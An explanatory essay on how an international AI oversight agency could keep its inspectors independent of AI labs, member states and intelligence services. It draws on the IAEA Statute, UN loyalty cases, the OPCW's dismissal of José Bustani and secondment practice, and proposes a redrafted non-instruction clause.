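# Staff independence and conflict-of-interest rules for an international AI agency

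## Why an AI agency would depend on the people it must be independent of

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set rules for advanced AI, inspect the companies that develop it, or verify an agreement between states to limit it. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Like the IAEA, an AI agency would have member states that vote and fund it, and a secretariat of permanent staff led by a director general. Staff independence rules are the oaths, disclosure duties, hiring limits and job restrictions meant to keep those staff working only for the organisation.

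Independence and conflict-of-interest rules matter more for AI than for most technical fields. Many of the people best able to judge the most capable AI systems work, or recently worked, for the few companies that build them. Much of the evidence about hidden projects would come from the intelligence services of the agency's members.

### What the agency would do, and what exists instead

The proposals differ in how much power they would give the agency. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an agency that would begin with the testing work of national institutes, then write safeguards, monitor whether states keep to them, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres, the large computing sites where companies train AI. He would also tie the agency to trade by letting only states with a certified regulatory regime import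 the most advanced chips. A country could therefore lose its supply after an inspector's adverse report.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a far stricter design. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers want governments to halt the race to superintelligent AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic steps spent on training) and require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone running a cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to accept continuous on-site checks. Agency staff would examine the training code and data, keep a list of permitted methods, call for copies of a model while it trained, and order a pause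 if monitoring turned up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Who decides what is worrisome matters a good deal, because an inspector could favour a company by interpreting an ambiguous result generously, without falsifying anything.

No such agency exists as of December 2026. The closest by name is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which representatives of 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). No G7 or EU country joined, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. The United Nations has a scientific panel that gathers evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments meet. Both resemble proposals in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which also recommended a "light, agile"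 office in the UN Secretariat. Several governments run AI safety institutes that test models, but *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had no regulatory powers.

Several proposals for governing AI were under discussion in autumn 2026. Digital Journal reported one in September, in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The same month, more than 30 countries backed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, urging governments to explore whether AI needs a new institution. *Look to the Skies*, a Regroup Playbook newsletter surveying the competing plans, also describes a proposal from OpenAI's leaders for an IAEA-style authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados,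 Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start talks on a common framework for managing AI risk. He wanted it within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The United States is an obstacle to any international AI agency with inspectors. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". His understanding with Xi Jinping that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI does not appear in any written statement. An agency that both powers would join seems some way off, but lighter forms of oversight already face the same staffing problem because they draw on the same people. Frontier labs have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work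 inside a company with employee-like access, and Regroup Playbook raises the question of who evaluates them.

### A few thousand people, and a handful of employers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 names: 470 contributors in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5, 1,135 in Google's report on Gemini 1.5, 559 in the paper on Meta's Llama 3, and between 168 and 199 in each of the papers on three Chinese models. They then nearly doubled the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little to count. They also report a common belief that the group critical to frontier development is much smaller, probably in the hundreds. Their evidence for this is thin, consisting of an interview in which David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research lab, put the number of people he would trust with a giant computing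 budget at "sub-150".

Both numbers are rough, and the smaller one, Luan's, counts people who could build a frontier model, which an agency's staff would not need to do. Someone who checks training code against a list of permitted methods has to read it expertly, but that is a more common skill. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and many of those people could learn the job. But they could not easily learn from outside how a lab would hide something, such as by giving a new method an old name or setting up a test so that the model looks harmless. Recent experience inside a lab is hard to replace for that work, so the agency would fill its most sensitive posts from the thousands, or the hundreds, rather than the 70,000.

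Those candidates come from very few places. Belfield expects international governance to concentrate on five to ten companies. If the agency's work were divided evenly among them, an inspector barred from cases involving a former employer could not work on a tenth to a fifth of the caseload, and the share would double for an inspector who had worked at two of the companies. Nuclear suppliers are less concentrated, since Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment, compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

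Not every former lab employee would act as the lab's agent. Nearly 1,400 employees of top AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That number is large compared with MIRI's 5,000, even if the two counts do not cover the same kinds of staff. Some recruits would arrive as critics of their old employer, which is also a conflict of interest, and the employer would be quick to point it out.

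The agency would also have to compete with the labs for these people, and public bodies have had little money to compete with. Budgets show the gap, though less precisely than salaries would. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that the American institute had $10 million for 2024/25 and around a dozen staff, while the British one had about £100 million to last until 2030 and dozens of researchers. At $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, the entire American budget would have bought about 320 chips. Belfield expected in 2024 that a single frontier training run would soon cost billions of dollars, and later tens of billions. A company spending that much can outbid a public pay scale for almost anyone it wants. It can also pay partly in shares, which leave people with a financial stake in the company after they leave.

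If a treaty halted frontier training, the labs would stop competing with the agency for researchers, at least for the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues expect that some researchers would lose their jobs, and they cite Project Overcast, the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for paying experts well to work in a state's interest. But a researcher whose career and shares had lost their value because of the halt might later join the agency staff who advise on whether to lift it.

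Machines could do part of the inspecting. The IAEA already collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips. But they judge that chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to be on site until the technology matures. Even then, people would have to design the devices and interpret the data, and the natural designers would be engineers from the chip and AI companies.

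### Why verification also needs people from the security world

Finding an undeclared data centre takes different skills from counting the chips in a declared one. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies locate chips by combining supply-chain records, power consumption, satellite images, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They also propose interviews with researchers who used to do work that the treaty forbids. They point out that the IAEA has benefited from intelligence from member states, including satellite imagery and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment.

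It would be dangerous for the agency to accept material from governments on trust. A government may supply a genuine photograph with a misleading caption, or share everything it knows about a rival while withholding what it knows about an ally. The agency would need people who can judge sources and recognise forgeries, and most of them learned those skills in an intelligence service.

It would also need people who can keep secrets from intelligence services. Belfield cites a five-level security scale for AI companies from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no company met the third level, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. He thinks companies may need help from their state's intelligence and security agencies to reach the top levels, which should hold off a hostile state. An agency that received copies of models from several companies, as in the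 MIRI draft, would be a more valuable target than any one company. Its security staff would probably also come from intelligence and security agencies.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies run large computing centres, and Scher and colleagues accept that these may get fewer visits from foreign inspectors. A host government might well admit only inspectors who hold a security clearance, which is a government's permission to handle its secrets. The government that grants a clearance can withdraw it, and the inspector could then no longer work at those sites.

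### Three forms of capture

A public body is captured when it comes to serve those it oversees, or one powerful member, instead of its mandate. An AI agency could be captured by a company, a member state, or an intelligence service that used it as cover. The three should be considered separately because they reach staff in different ways.

A company would capture the agency mainly through the revolving door, the movement of people between an overseer and the organisations it oversees. A former lab employee brings friendships and a sense of how much risk is normal. She may still hold shares whose price depends on her own findings, and if she hopes to go back, she has a reason to be agreeable now. A company can also pay people while they work at the agency, by lending it an engineer or funding a post. An inspector who spends years inside one lab may come to see its problems as the lab does.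 Capture is hard to prove because none of this requires bad faith. Araujo and colleagues report that critics have a milder worry about the national institutes, that their close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

**Capture by a member state** can happen without any shareholding. It usually happens through secondment, in which a home employer lends the agency an employee, keeps their job open and often pays their salary. Similarly, a member state or another sponsor may pay for a specialist to work at an international organisation as a "cost-free expert". In principle, all agency staff are international civil servants, who owe professional loyalty to the organisation alone and take no instructions from any government. In practice, they may have a pension, a family and a next promotion at home. For AI, the temptation to influence staff would be strongest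 in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, where state and company interests overlap. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs needed to keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua. Either government could press an inspector on a company's behalf without the company asking.

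**An intelligence service that uses the agency as cover** wants access to the building, the network, the names of the engineers and the copy of the model, and may have no interest in changing the agency's verdict. It can place an officer on the staff, recruit someone already there, or lend equipment that collects more than the inspection requires. The agency's reports could stay accurate throughout, so a review of their quality would not reveal the spying. The damage comes when the inspected state discovers or merely suspects the spying and shuts the inspectors out, as happened to the United Nations inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s. An AI inspector could see military workloads and model weights (the numbers that make up a model) worth billions, so a state would have reason for suspicion from the first day.

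Avoiding one kind of dependence makes another harder to avoid. An agency that refused to hire anyone from the labs would have to borrow experts from governments. If it refused borrowed staff as well, it would need a budget that could match the labs' pay. And if it hired nobody with an intelligence background, it would have to accept its members' tips without being able to check them. So the rules that other organisations have developed mostly try to cut one particular tie rather than exclude the person who has it.

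| Route to the staff member | Who could use it | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|
| Past employer: friendships, habits of thought, old confidentiality duties | Company, state | Disclosure of earlier jobs; recusal, which is withdrawal from a decision in which the official has a personal interest |
| Present paymaster: someone else pays the salary or keeps the old job open | Company, state | Limits on secondment and on cost-free experts |
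| Shares or other money that depends on a lab's success | Company | Disclosure; divestment, which is the sale of the holding; recusal where a sale is impossible |
| Long posting inside one lab | Company | Rotation of inspectors between sites |
| Future job with a lab or a home ministry | Company, state | Fixed terms; a cooling-off period, during which certain jobs or contacts are forbidden |
| Security clearance, or a hidden tie to a service | State, intelligence service | The agency's own vetting; limits on intelligence links; the one-way rule, under which an inspectorate may receive intelligence from states but gives none back |
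| Home-state pressure through career, pension or family | State, intelligence service | The oath of sole loyalty; the non-instruction clause, under which staff neither seek nor receive instructions from outside the organisation |

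## The oath of sole loyalty and Article VII of the IAEA Statute

For about a century, the standard defence against government pressure on international officials has been an oath of sole loyalty paired with a non-instruction clause. The IAEA has both, and the drafter of an AI treaty would probably start by copying its text.

### Article VII, clause by clause

Article VII of the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, covers staff in seven lettered paragraphs. Their wording has not changed since 1956, as a comparison with the UK Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958) confirms.

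Under Article VII.A of the IAEA Statute, the Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference, where each member state has one vote. The Board is the smaller and stronger body, and ten of its seats go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) say this is because most of the contributions would come from a very few states with fissionable material or uranium, and only those states had negotiated the earlier drafts. A similar bargain for AI would seat the United States and China on the board, so the two governments with the most to hide from inspectors would help choose the agency's head.

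Paragraph B lets the Director General appoint and organise the staff, but "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. This limits the protections that follow, because the Board is not an outside source. If a majority of governors orders the Director General to drop an inquiry, the non-instruction clause offers no ground for refusing, so a state that can win a Board vote does not need to pressure an inspector. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, a doctoral thesis by a lawyer who had worked for the UN and NATO, finds that international organisations typically forbid instructions from individual member states but expect the secretariat to carry out whatever the governing body decides.

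Paragraph C provides for qualified scientific and technical staff but keeps the permanent staff "to a minimum". The IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) capped fixed-term contracts at five years, with no right to renewal, and allowed the Director General to borrow staff from other employers. A small permanent core keeps skills current, which an AI agency would badly need. But many inspectors would have to think about their next job while judging their likely next employer.

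Under paragraph D, the paramount consideration in hiring is "efficiency, technical competence, and integrity". Members' contributions to the agency and a wide geographical spread come second. For an AI agency, technical competence favours recruiting from the labs. But integrity is on the same list, so the agency could turn down the strongest engineer because of his shares and still claim to be hiring on merit. The reference to contributions is less helpful because it gives a large donor a respectable argument for more posts. Tavadian describes states that make voluntary funding conditional on hiring their nationals, and organisations that dare not refuse the money.

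Paragraph E leaves pay and dismissal to regulations made by the Board, within general rules approved by the General Conference.

Under paragraph F, the core of the article, staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency". They must avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials, and they may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. In return, each member state promises to respect the international character of the staff's responsibilities and not to influence the staff.

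The secrecy duty is stricter in the regulations than in the treaty. Under the 1975 text, staff could not use inside information for private advantage or publish anything based on it without written approval, and these duties continued after they left. An AI inspector might still leave knowing which training methods had failed at three companies, and that knowledge could be worth more to a fourth than any document. A rule can forbid her to tell her new employer, but it can hardly stop her from steering colleagues away from those methods, and nobody would be able to tell that she had.

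The members' promise covers a state's intelligence services, which are part of the state. It does not cover companies, because they are not members. This gap mattered less in 1956 because governments held most of the sensitive nuclear material.

Under Paragraph G, the term "staff" includes guards, who have keys and see who comes and goes. Their equivalent in an AI agency would be the system administrator.

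### From the League of Nations to Vienna

Before the First World War, the host country's civil servants ran most of the early international secretariats. Tavadian traces the move away from this practice to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In May 1920, a report by the British statesman Arthur Balfour called for staff with a sense of "international allegiance", and the League's first staff regulations, in 1922, made officials answerable to its Secretary-General alone. Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General, did much to put the principle into practice.

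Only the staff regulations protected the independence of the League's secretariat. No League treaty required member states to refrain from influencing the staff, and Tavadian describes how that independence eroded under Drummond's successor, Joseph Avenol.

Article 100 of the UN Charter of 1945 forbids staff to take instructions from any government or other outside authority. It was also the first text in which member states promised not to try to influence the staff. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration in hiring, with due regard to geographical diversity. Corell, a former UN legal counsel, notes that Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, saw the first paragraph of Article 100 as the League's legacy.

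Article VII follows both Charter articles closely, with a few changes. For hiring, it changes "competence" to "technical competence" and adds members' contributions to geography as a consideration. The Charter has members respect the "exclusively international" character of staff duties, but the Statute has only "international". The General Conference restored "exclusively" a year later, in the IAEA's *General Principles to Be Observed in the Provisional Staff Regulations* (1957). The most important change for AI is in the ban on outside instructions, where the Statute replaces "authority" with "source".

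### The oath is narrower than the clause

In the oath published by the IAEA, the Director General swears to let only the Agency's interest guide his work and conduct. He also promises that he will neither ask for nor accept instructions about his duties from "any Government or other authority external to the Agency". Under the 1975 regulations, he took the oath aloud at a public meeting of the General Conference. Other staff took an almost identical oath, either aloud before him or in writing, and could affirm or promise instead of swearing.

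The treaty clause applies to staff "in the performance of their duties", while the oath also covers an official's general conduct. An inspector who never took outside instructions but advised a lab's investors on weekends would find it hard to reconcile that work with the oath.

The oath is narrower than Article VII about who may not give instructions. Article VII's "any source" plainly includes a company, a shareholder or an old friend. The oath's "authority" suggests a body with some official power, which makes it hard to include a venture capital fund. The 1957 principles and the 1975 regulations also use "authority", as does an older edition of the United Nations staff rules, whose wording is so similar that the IAEA probably took the phrase from there. A lawyer could argue that the treaty prevails over the texts beneath it, but staff still swear to the narrower version. The *Standards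 of Conduct for the International Civil Service* (2023), a guide for staff across the UN system, avoid the problem by barring instructions from "any Government, person or entity".

A smaller difference is that the Statute forbids staff to "receive" instructions, while the oath forbids them to "accept" them. "Accept" is fairer, because an official cannot prevent a ministry from calling him with instructions. But it also gives a guilty official a defence, because he can admit that the ministry called and deny that he agreed to anything.

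Neither text requires staff to give up their opinions, and the 1975 regulations explicitly let them keep their national sentiments and their political and religious convictions. During the Cold War, people seriously disputed whether anyone could hold such convictions and still act impartially. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Hammarskjöld (1961) opened his Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, with that remark and answered that an official may have sympathies, so long as he knows them and does not let them influence his work. An AI agency would face Khrushchev's objection about staff who believe deeply that AI will save the world or end it. Hammarskjöld's answer works for them too, but it relies on self-discipline that an outsider cannot inspect.

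### Discipline, tribunals and immunity

The first sanction for breaking the oath is losing the job. Under the IAEA regulations of 1975, the Director General could discipline staff for unsatisfactory conduct and dismiss them immediately for serious misconduct. After a report from a special advisory board, he could also end a permanent appointment if the official fell short of the Statute's standard of integrity or had concealed certain facts when hired. For heads of division and above, he had to consult the Board of Governors first, so states that an official had annoyed could have a say in whether he stayed.

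Staff usually cannot take such disputes to a national court, because international organisations are immune from being sued there, so they go to special staff tribunals. Employees of the IAEA and many other bodies use the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency for labour standards. The UN has a Dispute Tribunal and an Appeals Tribunal. Cases take time. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1513* (2025) concerns an official who in March 2022 took over a post that an outside donor had agreed to fund. The Dispute Tribunal ruled in December 2023, and the Appeals Tribunal ruled in 2025.

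The judges have to be independent too. Member states elect the UN Dispute Tribunal's judges in the General Assembly. A Romanian judge won a seven-year seat with 109 votes, and Romania's foreign ministry credited both a campaign it had coordinated and vetting by a UN council, according to Romania Insider's *Romania secures UN Dispute Tribunal judge position after international competition*. This is no reason to doubt the judge, but it means that people accused of serving governments would argue their cases before judges whom governments had campaigned for.

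Immunity also protects individual officials of international organisations, who generally cannot be brought before a national court over what they say or do in their official capacity. Without it, a government could answer an unwelcome inspection report by prosecuting its author. Immunity exists for the organisation's benefit, and the organisation can waive it. Under the 1975 regulations, an IAEA official had to report any question of immunity to the Director General at once. The Director General decided whether to waive immunity, consulting the Board where appropriate, but only the Board could waive the Director General's own.

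Taking bribes or selling secrets is not an official act, so in principle immunity would not protect an AI inspector who traded shares based on her own findings. But a prosecutor would need the agency's files to show what she knew and when. National courts normally have no access to international organisations' files, and an agency that feared embarrassment could refuse to release them. An AI treaty could require the Director General to waive immunity and release the relevant records whenever an outside panel found credible evidence of corruption or espionage.

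### What an oath can do about a secret

Taking the UN oath did not stop Valentin Gubitchev or Arkady Shevchenko from spying. In March 1949 the FBI arrested Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer on the UN staff, together with Judith Coplon, a US Justice Department employee who was carrying documents from the department. A jury convicted him of espionage the next year, and the courts rejected the argument that his UN post made him immune. Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who had become a UN Under-Secretary-General, passed information to the CIA for more than two years before he defected in 1978.

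An oath does not detect breaches, and a person who intends to break it will swear it anyway. It can still help by giving an honest official a reason to refuse a request without sounding disloyal, which is useful when the request comes from her own government. It also makes dismissal lawful once there is evidence of a breach.

Hidden instructions are hard to prove because they are usually spoken. A lie on a hiring form is easier to prove. Under the 1975 regulations, the Director General could dismiss someone who had deliberately withheld facts, or disclosed them incorrectly or incompletely, if the person had a duty to disclose those facts and they were serious enough to prevent the appointment.

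Both conditions would matter for AI. If the application form did not ask about private share sales or contacts with an intelligence service, a candidate who did not mention them would break no rule. And an agency that routinely hired former lab employees could not easily argue that it would have rejected a candidate over an undeclared consultancy with a lab. The remedy is to make a false answer a ground for dismissal, even if the agency would have hired the candidate after a true one.

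### The American loyalty checks

The oath faced its first major test when the United States questioned the loyalty of its own citizens on the UN staff. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury in New York questioned American UN employees about Communist ties. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination, and Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, dismissed a number of them. On 9 January 1953 President Truman signed Executive Order 10422, under which the US government investigated Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to, and sent the findings to the Secretary-General. The standard was whether there was reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the United States.

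The order tested for loyalty to the United States, not to the UN. A secret Soviet agent would have failed the UN's own test too, but a Communist who did her UN work honestly would have failed only the American one. Supporters of the order could argue that nobody had given an instruction, because Washington sent information and the Secretary-General still made the decision. The Charter also requires integrity, and spying was a real danger, as the Gubitchev case had shown four years earlier. The effect on those who stayed is harder to measure, but an official who knows that her government has a file on her, and that her employer reads it, has a reason to be careful about offending that government. The order could have these effects without any instruction of the kind that Article 100 forbids.

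In 1953 the UN's tribunal awarded compensation to eleven of the dismissed employees. The United States opposed payment, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to pay. On 13 July 1954 the Court answered, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly could not, because the tribunal was a true judicial body whose final judgments bound the organisation, including the Assembly that had created it. The eleven employees received compensation but were not reinstated.

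A second set of cases, at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, dealt more directly with independence. Several American employees refused to cooperate with the loyalty board that President Eisenhower had set up under the order, and UNESCO's Director-General, himself an American, declined to renew their contracts. In 1955 the ILO tribunal ruled for the employees, reasoning that the head of an international organisation cannot help one member state carry out its own policy. The International Court upheld the validity of those rulings in 1956. The American order remained in force after these rulings, but in 1986 a US federal court found it unconstitutional in *Hinton v. Devine*.

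The same thing could easily happen at an AI agency. The United States or China might offer to vet its own nationals before they inspected anything, and each would have a plausible security argument. The ruling in the UNESCO cases suggests a workable rule. The agency may accept facts about a candidate from a government, as it may from anyone, but it must investigate them itself, apply its own test, and give no weight to a government's finding of disloyalty.

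### The removal of José Bustani

The best-documented attack on an agency head came half a century later, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants much as the IAEA inspects nuclear ones. The main source is the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003. José Bustani, a Brazilian, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, member states extended his appointment by acclamation to May 2005.

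On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked Bustani to resign. The United States, a major funder of the OPCW, accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani maintained that the organisation had bowed to political pressure. He has since said that the real cause was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there a year before the American invasion. The tribunal did not decide which account was right.

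On 21 March the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, voted on an American motion of no confidence. Seventeen states supported it, five opposed it and eighteen abstained, so it fell well short of the required two thirds of the Council's members. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which voted on 22 April to dismiss him immediately, by 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions. The full conference counts only yes and no votes towards the two thirds, so the support of fewer than half the states taking part was enough. Under the same rule, the Council motion would have passed with 17 of 22 votes.

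Bustani sued, and the OPCW argued that he was not a "staff member", that his dismissal was a political act no tribunal could review, and that he could have sought negotiation or arbitration. The tribunal rejected these arguments. The chemical weapons treaty has its own non-instruction clause, which covers the Director-General together with the inspectors, and the judges relied on it to conclude that he was an international civil servant like the inspectors. Ending his contract early was therefore an administrative decision, even if the reasons were political and the OPCW's highest body had made it.

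On the merits, the tribunal held that the independence of international officials is "an essential guarantee" for the organisations as well as for the officials. If the states that appoint a head could remove him at will, he would be exposed to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify early dismissal, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the head's defence. Bustani had been given no such hearing. The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded him his salary up to May 2005, 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had asked for a million euros for moral injury, which he meant to give to the OPCW's aid programme. He had not asked for his job back, and by then he had a successor.

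Nobody had proved that Bustani broke his oath. The complaint was that a member state had broken its own obligation, but the judgment could impose nothing on that state. The OPCW had to pay, using contributions from all its members, including those that had voted against dismissal. A government that wanted a new Director-General could tolerate that cost.

The judgment may still have made the next attempt harder. Thévenot-Werner (2026), in *Report on General Principles as applied by International Administrative Tribunals*, argues that staff tribunals have at least an implied power to apply general principles of law that bind the organisations themselves. The Bustani ruling is a clear use of that power. But governments rarely need to dismiss an agency head, and no tribunal will order them to reappoint one. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (2004) observes that most clashes between states and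 agency heads come to nothing, or end when the head fails to win a second term, as happened to the UN's Boutros Boutros-Ghali, or when the state leaves the organisation, as the United States left UNESCO.

Article VII explains how to appoint a Director General but does not mention removal. The United States used the same gap in the Chemical Weapons Convention to have José Bustani removed as head of the OPCW in 2002. An AI treaty should list the permitted grounds for removal, require a hearing before an outside panel, and calculate the necessary majority from all members, so that an abstention has the same effect as a vote against removal. It could also give the Director General a single, longer term, which would remove the incentive to seek reappointment.

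### A redraft for an AI agency

Since "any source" already includes companies, a new clause would not strictly have to name them. Naming them is still worthwhile. It removes the doubt that the word "authority" creates, and it tells a recruit from a lab in plain terms that her old manager now counts as an outsider. There is a precedent in the rules for the commission that oversees pay and conditions across the UN system. Its members may not take instructions from governments or, as a United Nations document quotes the rule, from "any secretariat or staff association" in the system. Those are the bodies with the most to gain from its decisions. One possible text for an AI agency would be:

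> The Director General, the staff and everyone else working for the Agency shall not seek, accept or act on any instruction, request or inducement concerning their work from any source outside the Agency. These sources include governments and their intelligence, security and police services; companies that develop covered AI systems or supply the means to do so, and anyone acting for them; holders of a significant financial interest in such companies; and past or prospective employers. Anyone bound by this article shall report any such approach within seven days. Each member shall refrain from such approaches and make them an offence for companies and persons under its jurisdiction.

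| Added phrase | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All other persons working for the Agency | Consultants, borrowed engineers, contract cleaners | A supplier's engineer who maintains the monitoring devices from his own office |
| Request or inducement | A former manager's plea to "look at it again"; a hint about a job | The favour that nobody asked for |
| Intelligence, security and police services | A recruit who is secretly on a service's payroll | A go-between whose real employer the official does not know |
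| Companies, and anyone acting for them | Labs, chip makers, cloud providers, their lawyers and lobbyists | An institute that takes a lab's money and shares its views without taking orders |
| Holders of a significant financial interest | Venture funds, state investment funds, large private shareholders | The inspector who owns the shares herself |
| Past or prospective employers | A ministry or lab that expects its employee back | The unspoken hope of being hired |
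| Report any such approach | An official who kept quiet about a meeting, even if nobody can prove what passed there | A conversation that leaves no trace |
| An offence under members' law | A company that presses an inspector | A company whose government will not prosecute |

Lawyers often read a general term that follows a list as limited to things like those on the list. A clause that named governments and spy agencies first and "other sources" last might therefore not cover an investor, so the general ban comes first and the list follows "without limitation".

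"Covered AI systems" needs a definition, or the clause would apply to every firm that builds a chatbot. The simplest choice is the threshold the treaty already uses, such as the MIRI draft's 10²² operations. "Significant" needs a numerical minimum. IAEA staff belong to the UN's pension fund, which invests in shares around the world, so without a minimum their pensions would count as a potential conflict of interest.

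The phrase about intelligence services is the hardest to apply, because a tip that inspectors should look at a particular site is a request. Labs also make proper requests, for example to correct a factual error in a draft report. The treaty would therefore need a small office that can lawfully receive all such messages in writing, log them and decide what to pass on. Sending one to an inspector's private phone instead would be a breach.

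Suppose an inspector who once worked at a lab finds an odd gap in the records of a training run. Her former manager writes to her that it is a logging fault and that it would be a pity to make a fuss. Under the IAEA's oath, she could reasonably say that he is not an authority and gave her no instruction. Under the redraft, his message is a request from a company that the clause names, and she must report it within a week. If she does not, an investigator can establish the breach from the message and the lack of an entry in the log. But if he never writes, and she leaves the gap out of her report because she remembers how often the logging failed, no wording of this clause would cover the omission.

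Governments would resist the last sentence of the redraft most, because it would oblige a state to prosecute one of its own leading labs for trying to sway a foreign or international official, perhaps toward a result the state itself had wanted. There is a precedent in anti-bribery treaties, which already require states to punish their companies for paying foreign officials. But bribery involves a payment, which leaves records, while the only evidence in a case like this might be a friendly message about a logging fault.

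## Secondment: staff who are paid or recalled by someone else

The non-instruction clause suits an official with one employer, but a seconded official has two. She can refuse every outside instruction, as the clause requires, while her home employer still decides whether she is promoted, whether she can stay another year and what job she returns to. These decisions can influence her without anyone giving her an instruction, so her protection has to come from the terms of the secondment.

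### Four kinds of loan

In UN law, "secondment" means that a government assigns an employee to the UN for a fixed period on defined terms, and the employee keeps the right to return to the government job. Knox (1991), in *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, takes this narrow definition from an earlier tribunal ruling. In everyday use, the word covers several arrangements, which differ in how dependent the seconded person remains on the original employer.

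The loosest tie to a home employer is a transfer with a right to return. An engineer leaves her employer or takes unpaid leave, signs an ordinary contract with the agency, and keeps only a written promise that her old employer will take her back. In a reimbursed loan, she stays on her home employer's payroll and the agency refunds the cost. A cost-free expert works at a sponsor's expense, but in the stricter version she is still the agency's employee. The tie is closest for staff whom a government supplies free and continues to employ. The UN calls them "gratis personnel".

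| Kind of loan | Who pays | Who promotes | Who can recall | Who gets the person back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer with a right to return | The agency | The agency | Nobody | The old employer, if she chooses to return |
| Reimbursed loan | The home employer, which the agency refunds | The home employer | The home employer, on the notice agreed | The home employer |
| Cost-free expert on a staff contract | The agency, with the sponsor's money | The agency | Nobody during the contract, but the sponsor can refuse an extension | The home employer, if it kept the job open |
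| Free government staff | The government | The government | The government | The government |

An inspector with a guaranteed right to return to her old job doesn't need to please every company that might hire her next, but she still has reason to please the one that gave the guarantee. The guarantee does little for her if it doesn't specify her grade and pay, since the company could honour it with a token position.

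### The quarrel over free staff at the United Nations

The United Nations' *Non-Reimbursable Loans of Personnel Services* (1976) permitted governments and other outside bodies to lend the UN people without charging for their salaries. Interns and development experts lent on these terms caused little trouble. In the 1990s, however, governments began supplying large numbers of people who did the Secretariat's own work. The UN called them "type II" gratis personnel.

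On 31 October 1996, 442 people were on loan to the UN, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997). The peacekeeping department had 141, mostly military officers. Another 112 worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which oversaw the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, 87 for the war crimes tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, and 64 for the humanitarian department. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that all 56 people in the peacekeeping division that handled field administration and logistics were on loan, and said he could not see what rare expertise that work required.

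A shortage of money was a large part of the reason the UN used free staff. Member states approved missions without paying for enough staff, and many were behind with their dues. Tanzania's delegate, who spoke for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, complained that some of the governments pressing hardest for cuts in the UN's budget saw little wrong with free staff.

His other complaint was that poorer countries could hardly take part, because a government that lent an officer had to support him in New York. Of 63 positions filled by lent officers at the tribunals, one had gone to a national of the group's 132 members. In peacekeeping, 13 of its members filled 32 of 125 such positions, although developing countries supplied thousands of the troops. The loans therefore gave rich states extra posts outside the rules on geographical balance.

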